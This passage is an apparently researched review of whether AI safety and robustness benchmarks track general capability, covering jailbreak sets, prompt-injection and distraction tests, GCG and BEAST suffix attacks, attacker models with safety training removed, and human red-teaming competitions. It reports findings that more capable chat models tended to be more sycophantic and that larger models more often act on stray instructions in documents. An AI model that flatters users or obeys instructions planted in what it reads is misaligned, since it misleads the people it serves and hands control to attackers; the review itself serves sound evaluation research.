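The correlation can also depend on the attack budget, which is the size of the change an attack is allowed to make. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared image models' scores on 106 benchmarks with their robust accuracy at three budgets. Some correlations shifted considerably as the budget increased, and many benchmarks of human-like behaviour correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets. The −41.8% for PGD was measured at a single budget, 8/255.

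Scoring format could also explain some of the contrast that Ren and colleagues found among the language tests. ANLI and AdvGLUE check labels against an answer key, as many capability benchmarks do, while the jailbreak sets need a judge to score free-text replies. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined how such differences affect the rankings of 53 models. In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge predicted their correlation better than whether they were said to measure the same thing. One multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the judged refusal tests. Ren and colleagues' data cannot separate the effect of scoring format from that of the type of test, because in their main comparison every jailbreak set used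 a judge and every older language test used labels.

### What a correlation leaves out

A capabilities correlation depends as much on the models tested as on the benchmark. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safety scores can rise together even if capability itself does nothing for safety. On WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, a model counts as safer the less it knows, and the correlations ranged from −81% to −88%. If developers began removing that knowledge from their best models, the correlation could turn positive without any change to the test. Someone who wanted a low correlation for a new benchmark could also get one by selecting models that produce it.

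The method's defenders largely accept this objection. They treat the correlation as a first estimate of which safety problems will remain as models grow, and they prefer to calculate it among models with similar training. The paper recommends reassessing benchmarks regularly as training techniques change. That seems a reasonable answer for forecasting, but it means that a published correlation is valid only for a limited time.

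Rank correlations also ignore the size of any gain. If the fixed test in the invented example had given scores of 30.0%, 30.2%, 30.1%, 30.3% and 30.4%, the correlation would still be 0.9, although the differences would be too small to advertise as progress. Ren and colleagues therefore say that a benchmark is most open to safetywashing when scores also rise steeply with capability. The slope of a fitted line equals the ordinary (Pearson) correlation multiplied by the spread of the benchmark scores and divided by the spread of the capabilities scores. Once the correlation is known, the slope adds information only about how widely the models' scores are spread, which some critics would prefer to see reported directly.

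The correlation also does not measure a benchmark's quality. Random scores would have a correlation near zero, and Ren and colleagues warn against treating a low correlation as a sign of a good benchmark. When the correlation is high, the failures a test finds can still be real and important. The high correlation suggests that ordinary progress in capability will probably reduce them, so dedicated safety research may do more good elsewhere.

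### What Ren and colleagues recommend

Ren and colleagues' first recommendation is that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation. This takes little work once a table of capability scores exists. They argue that measuring is better than guessing, because plausible arguments had supported opposite conclusions in nearly every area they tested. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests AI agents for unsafe tendencies, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote on which of two anonymous replies is better. Such figures are hard to compare when they use different measures of capability. An earlier version of the LMArena ranking had a correlation of only 62.1% with Ren and colleagues' capabilities score.

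Ren and colleagues also ask researchers to design benchmarks whose scores are not driven by capability, and developers to claim a safety improvement only when safety has improved by more than general progress would explain. They would rather build a correction for capability into the score than let people use any benchmark as long as they compare safety methods on the same model. They think such norms are too weak. In research on blurred and noisy images, for example, early measures corrected for a model's general accuracy, but later work drifted back to measures that did not.

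They draw an analogy with calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds errors in confidence to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, better Brier scores correlated 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When only the errors in confidence were measured, the correlation fell to 20.1%. Robust accuracy similarly mixes ability with resistance to attack.

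### Results on newer models

All these figures describe models from 2024 or earlier. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues came closest to a replication for jailbreaks. They put 50 forbidden requests into three published jailbreak templates and measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the correlation between capability and resistance was 0.08. When they expanded the set to 41 models from 12 organisations, the correlation was 0.34 (interval 0.03 to 0.60).

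That is the opposite sign from the −0.31 that Ren and colleagues found for human-written jailbreaks. The attacks, the capability measure and the models all differed between the studies, so the change can't be attributed to any one of them, and even the rise from 0.08 to 0.34 within the newer study could be chance. Still, the change in sign is a good reason not to quote the 2024 figure as a fact about current models. Capability also left much of the variation in safety scores unexplained. Among the more capable of the 41 models, scores on the jailbreak test ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

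The same study shows how easily results from a small group of models can mislead. Wang and colleagues measured how often each model recognised harmless records of other agents' behaviour as harmless, and how far it declined or failed to carry out harmful tasks. Across seven models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models it was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Results from an easy test can also mislead. With one of the three jailbreak templates, 11 of 22 models refused every request and so tied for the top score.

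Desai and colleagues used models from 31 families to check the broader claim about safety benchmarks. Because related models are similar, they calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole families. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, and the findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. The study supports the general finding, but it did not include ANLI, AdvGLUE or ImageNet-A, so it did not retest the figures for those benchmarks.

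*AgentPerturb* (2026) tests the most recent models. It disturbs the interactions of AI agents in controlled ways and measures the share of its original score that each model loses. A fall from 80 to 60 counts as a loss of 25%, which keeps weak models from looking robust merely because they had less to lose. More capable models tended to lose less, and the three most capable (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3) lost on average less than half as much as the others. But the study covered only ten models, and the correlation was not statistically significant on either of its two benchmarks. The models' robustness rankings on one benchmark were also almost unrelated to their rankings on the other.

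## Why fixed tests often get easier as models improve

The items in a fixed test don't change, so when later models score higher, the cause lies in the models or in how the builders chose and scored the items. Scores can rise in three ways. The builders may have kept only items that an older model got wrong, later models may have trained on published attacks, or the score may count correct answers to a task that better models do better anyway. The first two require a fixed test, but the third can also raise scores on a dynamic test.

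### Selection on an older model's errors

Take an invented pool of 1,000 questions. Model A gets 200 wrong. Model B, a newer one, gets 100 wrong, including 50 that A also missed. A team that wants a hard test could build it from these errors in several ways:

| Questions kept | Number | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 80% | 90% |
| A's errors | 200 | 0% | 75% |
| B's errors | 100 | 50% | 0% |
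| Errors of either model | 250 | 20% | 60% |
| Errors of both models | 50 | 0% | 0% |

Model B scores 10 points higher than model A on the whole pool, 75 points higher on the items A got wrong, and 50 points lower on the items B got wrong. Each model scores zero on its own errors only because those items were selected for its failures.

A scores zero on the set of its own errors partly because of bad luck. Suppose its developer trains A again from a different random start, and the new copy also gets 200 questions wrong, but only 140 of them are questions A missed. The copy answers the other 60 of A's errors correctly, so it scores 30% on the set although it is no better than A overall. Even a somewhat worse model would probably beat A on this set.

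The scores of later models are more informative. If A's and B's errors were unrelated, B would miss about 20 of A's 200 errors, matching its overall error rate of 10%. It misses 50, so B is 2.5 times as likely to miss one of these questions as an average question in the pool. If the same factor holds for a third model that gets 4% of the pool wrong, that model will miss 10% of A's errors and score 90%. An improvement from 90% to 96% on the pool then corresponds to one from 75% to 90% on the adversarial set. The adversarial set ranks the later models in the same order as the pool, with wider gaps, so its scores rise with general ability.

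The direction of the bias depends on the reference model, whose errors were used to build the test. Such a test can rank the reference model below a weaker one, as ANLI's later rounds rank RoBERTa below BERT. Fixed tests tend to get easier partly because their reference models are usually older than the models tested later. Scores may not rise quickly, though. DenseNet-121 did almost as badly on ImageNet-A as the reference models, so classifiers of that generation must have shared nearly all of these errors.

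The people who write test prompts can also introduce selection effects. Scale Labs, a research group at Scale AI, warned that its red teamers (people who attack models to test them) might write prompts that targeted the known weaknesses of familiar models. It had them practise on three commercial models that were not on its leaderboard, and left the 212 practice prompts out of the test. It also chose practice models that it thought unlikely to have been trained on the outputs of a leaderboard model, presumably because a model trained on another's outputs can share its weaknesses.

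One remedy is to replace the reference models regularly. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) runs existing attack algorithms on a small group of development models and selects a benchmark from the resulting prompts. Repeating the process with newer development models produces a newer benchmark. A ranking that includes the development models would still have the problem shown in the table.

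### Scoring by task accuracy

A model earns points on ANLI only for drawing the right inference, and on ImageNet-A only for naming the right object. Ordinary capability benchmarks require the same skills, so a model that gets better at the task scores higher even if it is no harder to attack. This would explain why AdvGLUE scores tracked capability about as closely as GLUE scores did.

Refusing a harmful request takes much less skill than answering it usefully. A model that answered every prompt with the same apology would get a perfect score on most jailbreak tests. More capable models may still refuse more reliably, because they recognise disguised requests or because their developers spent more on safety training, but the scoring doesn't guarantee this.

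Some less prominent results from Ren and colleagues fit this account. They ran three fixed parts of RuLES, a benchmark of whether models follow stated rules in 14 text scenarios. The correlation between scores and capability was 41.6% for straightforward cases, 23.5% when unrelated prompts might lead the model to break a rule, and 16.1% when a user tried to persuade it to break one. A plausible reason for the decline is that the straightforward cases test whether a model can understand and apply a rule, while the adversarial ones are more a test of whether it will follow a rule it understands. However, with only 26 models, the uncertainty around each figure is larger than the differences between the figures.

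Ren and colleagues found a wider gap between two of their ethics tests, both of which use prepared questions. Scores on ETHICS, where models judge everyday moral situations, had an 82.2% correlation with capability. For a test of sycophancy, or repeating whatever answer the user seems to prefer, the correlation was −66.8%, so more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge are more likely to rise with capability than scores on tests of behavioural tendencies, but they advise measuring each benchmark's correlation instead of relying on this distinction.

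### Exposure to published attacks

Once a test set is public, developers can train on it, either deliberately or accidentally, by collecting web pages that contain it. If A's developer added the 200 missed questions and their answers to the training data, the new version might score 100% on the set and still get about 200 of the next 1,000 questions wrong. Developers can also train on similar attacks, which is a normal way to make a model safer. The score then reflects a real improvement, but perhaps only against attacks of that kind.

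An experiment by Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, shows how large the effect can be. Their benchmark, DistractionIF, tests whether models ignore stray instructions in a document. They used the same procedure to generate 2,000 new items and trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on them by reinforcement learning. The benchmark has three formats, and the training items used only the first:

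| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DistractionIF, job and document in one message | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| DistractionIF, document first and job in a later message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| DistractionIF, job in the system prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |
| IFEval, general instruction following | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| IFBench, general instruction following | 28.6% | 29.3% |

The model became better at ignoring distractions, while its general ability to follow instructions hardly changed. It also improved on formats outside the training data, so it had learned more than the answers to particular items. But the training and test distractions came from the same pool, so the result does not show how well the model would ignore new kinds of distraction.

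Exposure raises the scores of models that have seen the attacks. This makes scores correlate with capability only because those models are usually newer, and newer models tend to be more capable. A reader can check for exposure by comparing models of similar ability from before and after a test's publication, or by comparing scores on public and private items. *FORTRESS* (2025), a set of adversarial prompts about national security and public safety, allows the second check because some of its prompts are public and others are private.

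Capability benchmarks have the same problem. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, now bases 60% of its Intelligence Index on tests with private questions or withheld answers. For one part of the index, it removed questions that had become too easy or were public.

Old refusal tests have also become easier. *Anthropic Red Team*, from the Stanford research group AIMS Lab, describes 995 prompts from conversations in which people attacked Anthropic's models. The conversations were once a dynamic test, and Stanford's HELM Safety project now reuses them as a fixed list. AIMS Lab marks the list as saturated across 81 models, which normally means that too many models score near the maximum for the test to tell them apart. It also marks as saturated a set of 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench project of Mazeika and colleagues, which HELM sends without any attack. Scores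 may have risen because models were exposed to the prompts or because safety training improved in general.

### Whether being fixed is the cause

Ren and colleagues' contrast between static and dynamic tests is easy to read as a claim that scores track capability because the inputs are fixed. The 2024 results would support that reading only if the tests with high correlations used fixed inputs, those with low correlations used inputs found by search, and the two groups did not differ in any other way that matters.

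The tests with high correlations were fixed, but so were the three jailbreak sets. Only PGD searches for attacks, so the language half of the comparison compares two groups of fixed tests. ANLI and AdvGLUE score a model on correct answers, while the jailbreak sets score it on resisting harmful requests. That difference explains the pattern at least as well as the difference between static and dynamic tests does.

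Conley and Chang (2026) repeat the claim in a broader form in a report for the technology company Cisco, stating that meta-analyses link attack success rates from single-turn prompts (one message, one reply) to growing capability. Ren and colleagues' meta-analysis does not support this for jailbreaks. All three of their jailbreak sets used single prompts, and more capable chat models tended to resist them slightly less often.

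The image comparison is between a fixed test, ImageNet-A, and a search, PGD, and both are scored by counting correct labels. But ImageNet-A was run on ordinary classifiers and PGD on an adversarially trained group, and the two groups shared only a plain ResNet-50. Running ImageNet-A on the adversarially trained models would show how much this difference matters. If the correlation between ImageNet-A scores and ordinary accuracy were much weaker in that group, much of the contrast between the two tests would be due to the choice of models.

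### A fixed test on which larger models do worse

DistractionIF uses fixed inputs, yet larger models in the Qwen3 family often do worse on it than smaller ones. This suggests that fixed inputs alone don't ensure that more capable models score higher.

Each item contains a document and one task, such as translating the document or extracting names and dates from it. Three fragments in the document look like instructions but are not meant for the model. One might be an editor's note, and another a remark in a forwarded email about the format of a different report. These fragments are not attacks, because nobody planted them to cause harm, but a model that follows them makes the same mistake that prompt injection exploits.

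Su and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write the items, using a pool of more than 40 kinds of distraction. They checked every scoring guide by hand and corrected the roughly 2% that contained mistakes. GPT-4o judges the responses. A model passes an item only if it completes the task, ignores all three distractions and gets the format right, so a model that refused everything would score zero.

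When answering directly, without first writing out their reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) passed 66.0% of items and the largest (235 billion) passed 37.6%. The decline appeared in all three formats.

Better instruction following can make a model more easily distracted by instructions inside a document. To be distracted, a model has to recognize that a fragment reads like an instruction, infer what it asks for and be able to carry it out. A small model may treat the whole document as plain text to copy or translate, while a larger one detects more of its structure and may act on a note about formatting in an attempt to be helpful.

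A hypothetical example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose each item contains three distractions, and a model passes if it does the main job acceptably and acts on none of them. Assume also that these events are independent. A small model that does the job 70% of the time and acts on each distraction 3% of the time passes 0.70 × 0.97³, or about 64% of items. A large model that does the job 95% of the time but acts on each distraction 25% of the time passes 0.95 × 0.75³, or about 40%. The large model fails more often, despite being much better at the job, because it is more likely to act on at least one of the three distractions.

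Su and colleagues looked for the cause in the probabilities that models assign to text. They compared responses using perplexity, which is lower for text that is more predictable to the model, and divided the perplexity of distracted responses by that of correct ones. A high ratio means that the distracted response is much less predictable than the correct one. The ratio was 2.24 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 1.30 for one with 32 billion. They interpret this as larger models losing the distinction between the two kinds of response.

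This evidence is weaker than the scores. The distracted responses were 131 failures of the 235-billion-parameter model, so this sample, too, was selected on one model's errors. That model's writing may resemble that of larger models in the same family, whatever the content. The ratio also does not track the benchmark closely. In the training experiment, it rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, while the pass rate in the single-message format rose by 12 points.

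The inverse trend also has limits. Letting the models reason before answering lowered the scores of Qwen3's dense models, which use the whole network for every token, at sizes up to about 32 billion parameters. It raised the scores of the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of design and size. The leading commercial models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better than the others, so the trend may not hold across developers. Gemini 3 Pro may have had an advantage because it wrote the test items and the reference answers. The results show that more capable models do not always score higher on a fixed test, but they do not show that capable models in general are easier to distract.

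### The four combinations

Whether a test is fixed and how the tester scores it are separate choices, and they give four combinations:

| | Points for doing a task correctly | Points for refusing or resisting |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed inputs** | ANLI: 81.5%. ImageNet-A: 97.9%. DistractionIF: larger Qwen3 models did worse when answering directly | Three jailbreak sets: −28% to −43% on models up to 2024. A different set on newer models: 8% and 34% |
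| **Inputs searched for on each model** | PGD: −41.8%, on adversarially trained image models only | November 2026 competition: attackers broke models on 0.3% to 11.4% of attempts, with no correlation reported |

The percentages are correlations with capability, except in the last cell. That cell gives the range across 24 ranked models in a public competition run by Gray Swan, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. The 2024 study had no test of this kind.

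The top row is the most useful because it shows that being fixed is not enough to give a test a high correlation. Both cells contain fixed tests, but their correlations range from nearly 100% to below zero. The left column is harder to interpret because the ImageNet-A and PGD results come from different models.

Scoring does not explain everything either, since DistractionIF gives points for a correctly completed task. The correlations seem to be high when solving an adversarial item takes the same skill that capability benchmarks measure. More careful reading nearly always helps on ANLI. On DistractionIF, being better at spotting and carrying out instructions helps a model with the main task but also makes the distractions more effective.

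Keeping a test fixed still contributes indirectly to higher scores. Builders can select items that an old model got wrong, and developers can train on those items, only because the items stay the same. Running a new search against each model avoids both problems, but a more capable model can still score higher because it is better at the task.

### Recent refusal tests across many models

The fixed tests that companies now publish for current models mostly score refusal. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker includes two benchmarks of jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, each with results for 54 models. The score is the chance that a single attempt breaks the model's safeguards, so lower is better. Recent results include:

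| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan does not report a capabilities correlation alongside these results. One would be useful, because with 54 models even a correlation of about 0.27 would be statistically significant. Three models from two developers provide almost no evidence about this correlation, particularly since each developer chooses its own safeguards.

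Robustness can vary widely between developers. On the original FORTRESS prompts, where a higher risk score means more harmful help, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.05 and OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69. Both were among the strongest reasoning models of early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 almost never refused a harmless request, with an over-refusal score of 0.06 against 5.2 for o1, so the two developers evidently made different trade-offs between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the safety research organisation FAR.AI reports a similar spread among newer models. It ran the same attacks on four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest.

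How models rank also depends on the form of the attack. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 attacks spread over several messages, and the models ranked differently on the two tests. A correlation between capability and single-turn refusal might therefore not hold in longer conversations.

The newest broad measure is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced in *Toward a safer future* on 1 December 2026. It combines four public evaluations, including a version of FORTRESS, with a new one that applies common adversarial techniques to harmful requests. The index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the refusals. It includes harmless requests so that a model can't come top by refusing everything. It covers only harms that almost everyone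 condemns, and leaves out areas such as political bias, where the right response is a matter of judgment.

Artificial Analysis charts both the index and the refusal rate against its measure of capability but reports no correlation coefficient, and its test conditions would make one hard to interpret. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, where separate filters may block a request, and runs open-weight models without them. In October the best open-weight model scored 46 on the company's Intelligence Index, against 58 for the best closed model. If closed models are on average both more capable and better protected, safety will appear to rise with capability even if capability has no effect on it. The comparison is still realistic, since an attacker who downloads a model can leave out the filters, but it describes whole products and not just the models inside them.

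Ranking only open-weight models avoids this difference, and both Artificial Analysis and Arena publish such rankings. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes a new test of AI agents by Arena, the company behind the LMArena votes. Arena chose 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each to 15 models five times, with no added attack, in a sandbox without internet access. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small had the lowest rate, at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2%. Kimi K3.1 Pro also led Artificial Analysis's October capability ranking of open-weight models, so the most capable model on that list was among the safest in Arena's test, though Inkling 2 Small, which is sold as a small model, was safer.

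## Whether more capable models resist attacks searched for against them

Searching for new attacks against each model gives better evidence on whether capability itself makes a model harder to attack, because it avoids the selection and exposure effects that can favour newer models on fixed tests. Some researchers have run these searches in experiments that vary one thing, such as a model's size or how long it reasons. Others have compared released models, which differ in many ways at once.

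### Model size

Howe and colleagues studied the effect of model size by attacking models from two families. They used ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and the same training text, and several models from the newer Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its last layer and training it on 20,000 labelled examples. The classifiers judged film reviews, detected spam, and compared replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. The Pythia models also had two mechanical tasks, checking whether two passwords matched and whether one word was longer than another.

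Each attack added a short string to the input. The simplest attack tried random tokens until one worked. GCG adjusted ten tokens, separately for each case. BEAST built a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the most promising candidates at each step. The results include only cases that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack overturned almost all of the smallest Pythia model's correct answers but less than 20% of the largest model's. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on the word-length task. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam detection.

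Qwen2.5 models became steadily more robust with size on only one task, refusing harmful requests. Howe and colleagues think this is because they used the family's chat versions for that task, which had already received safety training. The comparison is also less even than on the other tasks. Only models with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% of the requests before any attack, so the attack was tried on fewer requests for the smaller models.

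Earlier research on image classifiers was more encouraging. In the studies that Howe and colleagues review, robustness improved with more unlabelled training data and with deeper or wider networks. But two studies of how robustness grows with computation, from 2023 and 2024, concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest attempts, a 2024 project called AdvXL, which used adversarial training on a network with about a billion parameters and roughly 5 billion examples. The network classified 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, and 71% when a strong standard attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255. The attack therefore overturned about 15% of the network's correct answers, even though its pixel changes were limited to half the size allowed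 in the PGD test that Ren and colleagues used.

### Size combined with adversarial training

Model size had a more consistent effect once Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers to resist attacks. In each round, they attacked the current version of a model, added 200 of the resulting inputs to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

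Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become equally robust, but they needed more computation in total because each round uses more. They were also more robust when the attack changed slightly. Howe and colleagues trained the models against attack strings at the end of the input, then tested them with the string 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string was at the very beginning, no model reliably resisted the attack.

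The attacker can also spend more. Howe and colleagues worked out how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of spam cases, and plotted it against the computation already spent on adversarial training. Both scales were logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

attack computation = k × (defence computation)ˢ

where k is a constant. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence would double the cost of the attack. The slope was below 1 for every model size they studied. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.5. Doubling the defence then multiplies the attacker's cost by only 2⁰·⁵, or about 1.4, and the defender has to spend 100 times as much to make the attack ten times as expensive. If both sides double their spending, the attack success rate rises.

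This compares growth rates, not total compute. A defender trains the model once, while an attacker who uses GCG in this way must run a new search for every case. The lines for larger models also lay higher on the plot, meaning the attacker needed more compute for a given amount of defence. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. But part of the effect arises because every attack step involves running the model, and larger models take more compute to run. The projection also goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from models of up to 12 billion parameters on a simple task.

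### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let the same model write more or fewer of them. This changes how capable the model is without changing its weights or safety training, so differences in training can't confound the comparison, as they can between different models.

Zaremba and colleagues tested attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic or mathematics problem and ignore everything in a marked part of the prompt. The attacker filled that part with text meant to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Some attacks filled it with many worked examples that gave the wrong answers the attacker wanted. In another attack, a language model wrote an attempt, read how it had failed, and tried again up to 25 times.

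More computation generally helped the attacker, but for any fixed attack, the success rate approached zero as the model reasoned longer. The same was true when the attacker planted instructions in a web page the model was reading. The one exception was when the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer. In that case, the success rate first rose with reasoning time and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think that with very little reasoning, the model could not work out what the attacker wanted. Su and colleagues suggested something similar about small models and stray instructions.

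An attacking program that could freely reword harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to how success was measured. The program often removed the harmful intent from a request, and the model then gave general information that its rules allowed. The automated judge compared that answer with the original request and counted the attack as a success.

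A separate test with people supports that explanation to some extent, because expert human judges decided what counted as a success. Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt on the other four levels:

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
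|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attempts come from a dynamic test and the percentages from a static one, and the lowest level looks weakest in both. People needed about 45% more attempts to succeed against level 5 than against level 3, but the two levels resisted transferred prompts almost equally well. This mismatch between the tests may be due to chance. If attempts are independent, an average of about 16 attempts based on 20 successes has a standard error of about 3.5, so only the difference between the lowest and highest levels is reasonably clear.

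Later studies found that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on the attacker's access and on the model. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust when they reasoned for longer, but became less robust if the attacker could see the reasoning. That makes sense for an attacker who wants information, since it has more chances to appear in a longer text, even if the final answer is a refusal. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested frontier models with attacks that adapted over several messages. Turning on extended reasoning made the same model substantially more robust, but model size had no systematic relationship with robustness.

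Attacks using images were harder to resist. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on pictures altered to fool Google's Bard. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pictures fooled o1 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time at the most reasoning shown. McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning can help only if the model still understands the attacked input well enough to follow its instructions.

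The researchers tested this on three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with no, moderate, or heavy adversarial training. A PGD search altered an image to make the model produce a particular insult, and in half of the tests the prompt told the model to ignore any text in the image. The researchers measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the insult is less likely. After 300 steps, the loss on the version with the most adversarial training was 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it. On the moderately trained version, it was 7.0 without the instruction and 7.2 with it. On the version without adversarial training, the attack succeeded despite the instruction.

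These figures come from only two runs per setting, but McDonald and colleagues found the same pattern with reasoning. InternVL 3.5, a larger model, gained little robustness from longer reasoning at first, but gained significantly after they retrained its image encoder to resist attacks. Extra reasoning therefore seems to help most when a model is already fairly robust, much as Howe and colleagues' larger models benefited more from each round of adversarial training.

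### When the attacker is also a language model

The strength of an attack such as TAP depends on the language model that writes its prompts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models.

The study used 22 attacker models and 29 target models. The attackers were all open models with their safety training removed so that they would not refuse to take part. The targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each pairing, the study ran up to four attack methods on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts per request, and kept the result of the most successful method. It measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

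More capable models were better attackers. Their success rate, averaged over the targets, rose almost in a straight line with their MMLU-Pro score. More capable targets were harder to break, and the attack success rate fell fastest once the target scored higher than the best attacker. Panfilov and colleagues describe this with a curve. They first convert each score p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. The attack success rate then follows

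logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The two numbers are the medians across the targets that fitted the pattern. The formula gives these success rates for some illustrative MMLU-Pro scores:

| Target's score | Attacker scoring 62% | Attacker scoring 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68% | 95% |
| 62% | 31% | 80% |
| 85% | 5% | 31% |

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. Suppose a laboratory keeps using an attacker with that score for several years while the models it tests improve from 40% to 85%. The attack success rate falls from 68% to 5%, and the models' robustness ranking matches their capability ranking exactly. The test is dynamic, since the laboratory runs a new search on every model, but its results correlate highly with capability because the attacker has not improved. If the laboratory had switched to an attacker that also scored 85%, attacks on the 85% model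 would have succeeded 31% of the time, the same rate as the old attacker's against a 62% model.

The standard version of TAP in HarmBench has this problem because it uses Mixtral 8x7B, a model from 2023, to write its prompts. A newer attacker makes the test harder again but makes the scores less comparable with older ones. Improving the judge, the model that scores prompts during the search, matters less. When Panfilov and colleagues counted all 25 attempts, replacing the judge hardly changed the success rate.

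The evidence about attackers is stronger than the evidence about targets. Panfilov and colleagues could test many attackers on the same target, which kept the target's safety training constant. The targets, however, differed in both safety training and capability, and newer models tend to have more of both. Capability accounted for 83% of the variation among targets (R² = 0.83), but this figure excludes four early Llama models that were much more robust than their capability scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute these exceptions to unusually heavy safety training. Later, more capable Llama models followed the general pattern.

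Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them in capability. The forecast represents a person by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, which is a crude stand-in for skill at attacking models. The researchers acknowledge that people can reuse a trick that worked for one kind of harmful request on other kinds. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, human attackers still broke all 24 ranked models.

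### Released models under human attack

Public competitions provide the largest comparisons of released models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to get 22 models to break the rules they had been given. Gray Swan, which hosted the competition, reported success rates ranging from 1.47% to 6.49%.

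A frequently quoted statistic comes from this competition. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concluded that more capable models do not reliably have stronger safeguards.

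Two details weaken that conclusion. The robustness figure is the average success rate of attacks selected from the competition, so it measures transferred attacks, not a new search against each model. Also, an R² of 0.097 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31. With the 19 models tested, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, describes the trend as slightly positive, with more capable models tending to do a little better.

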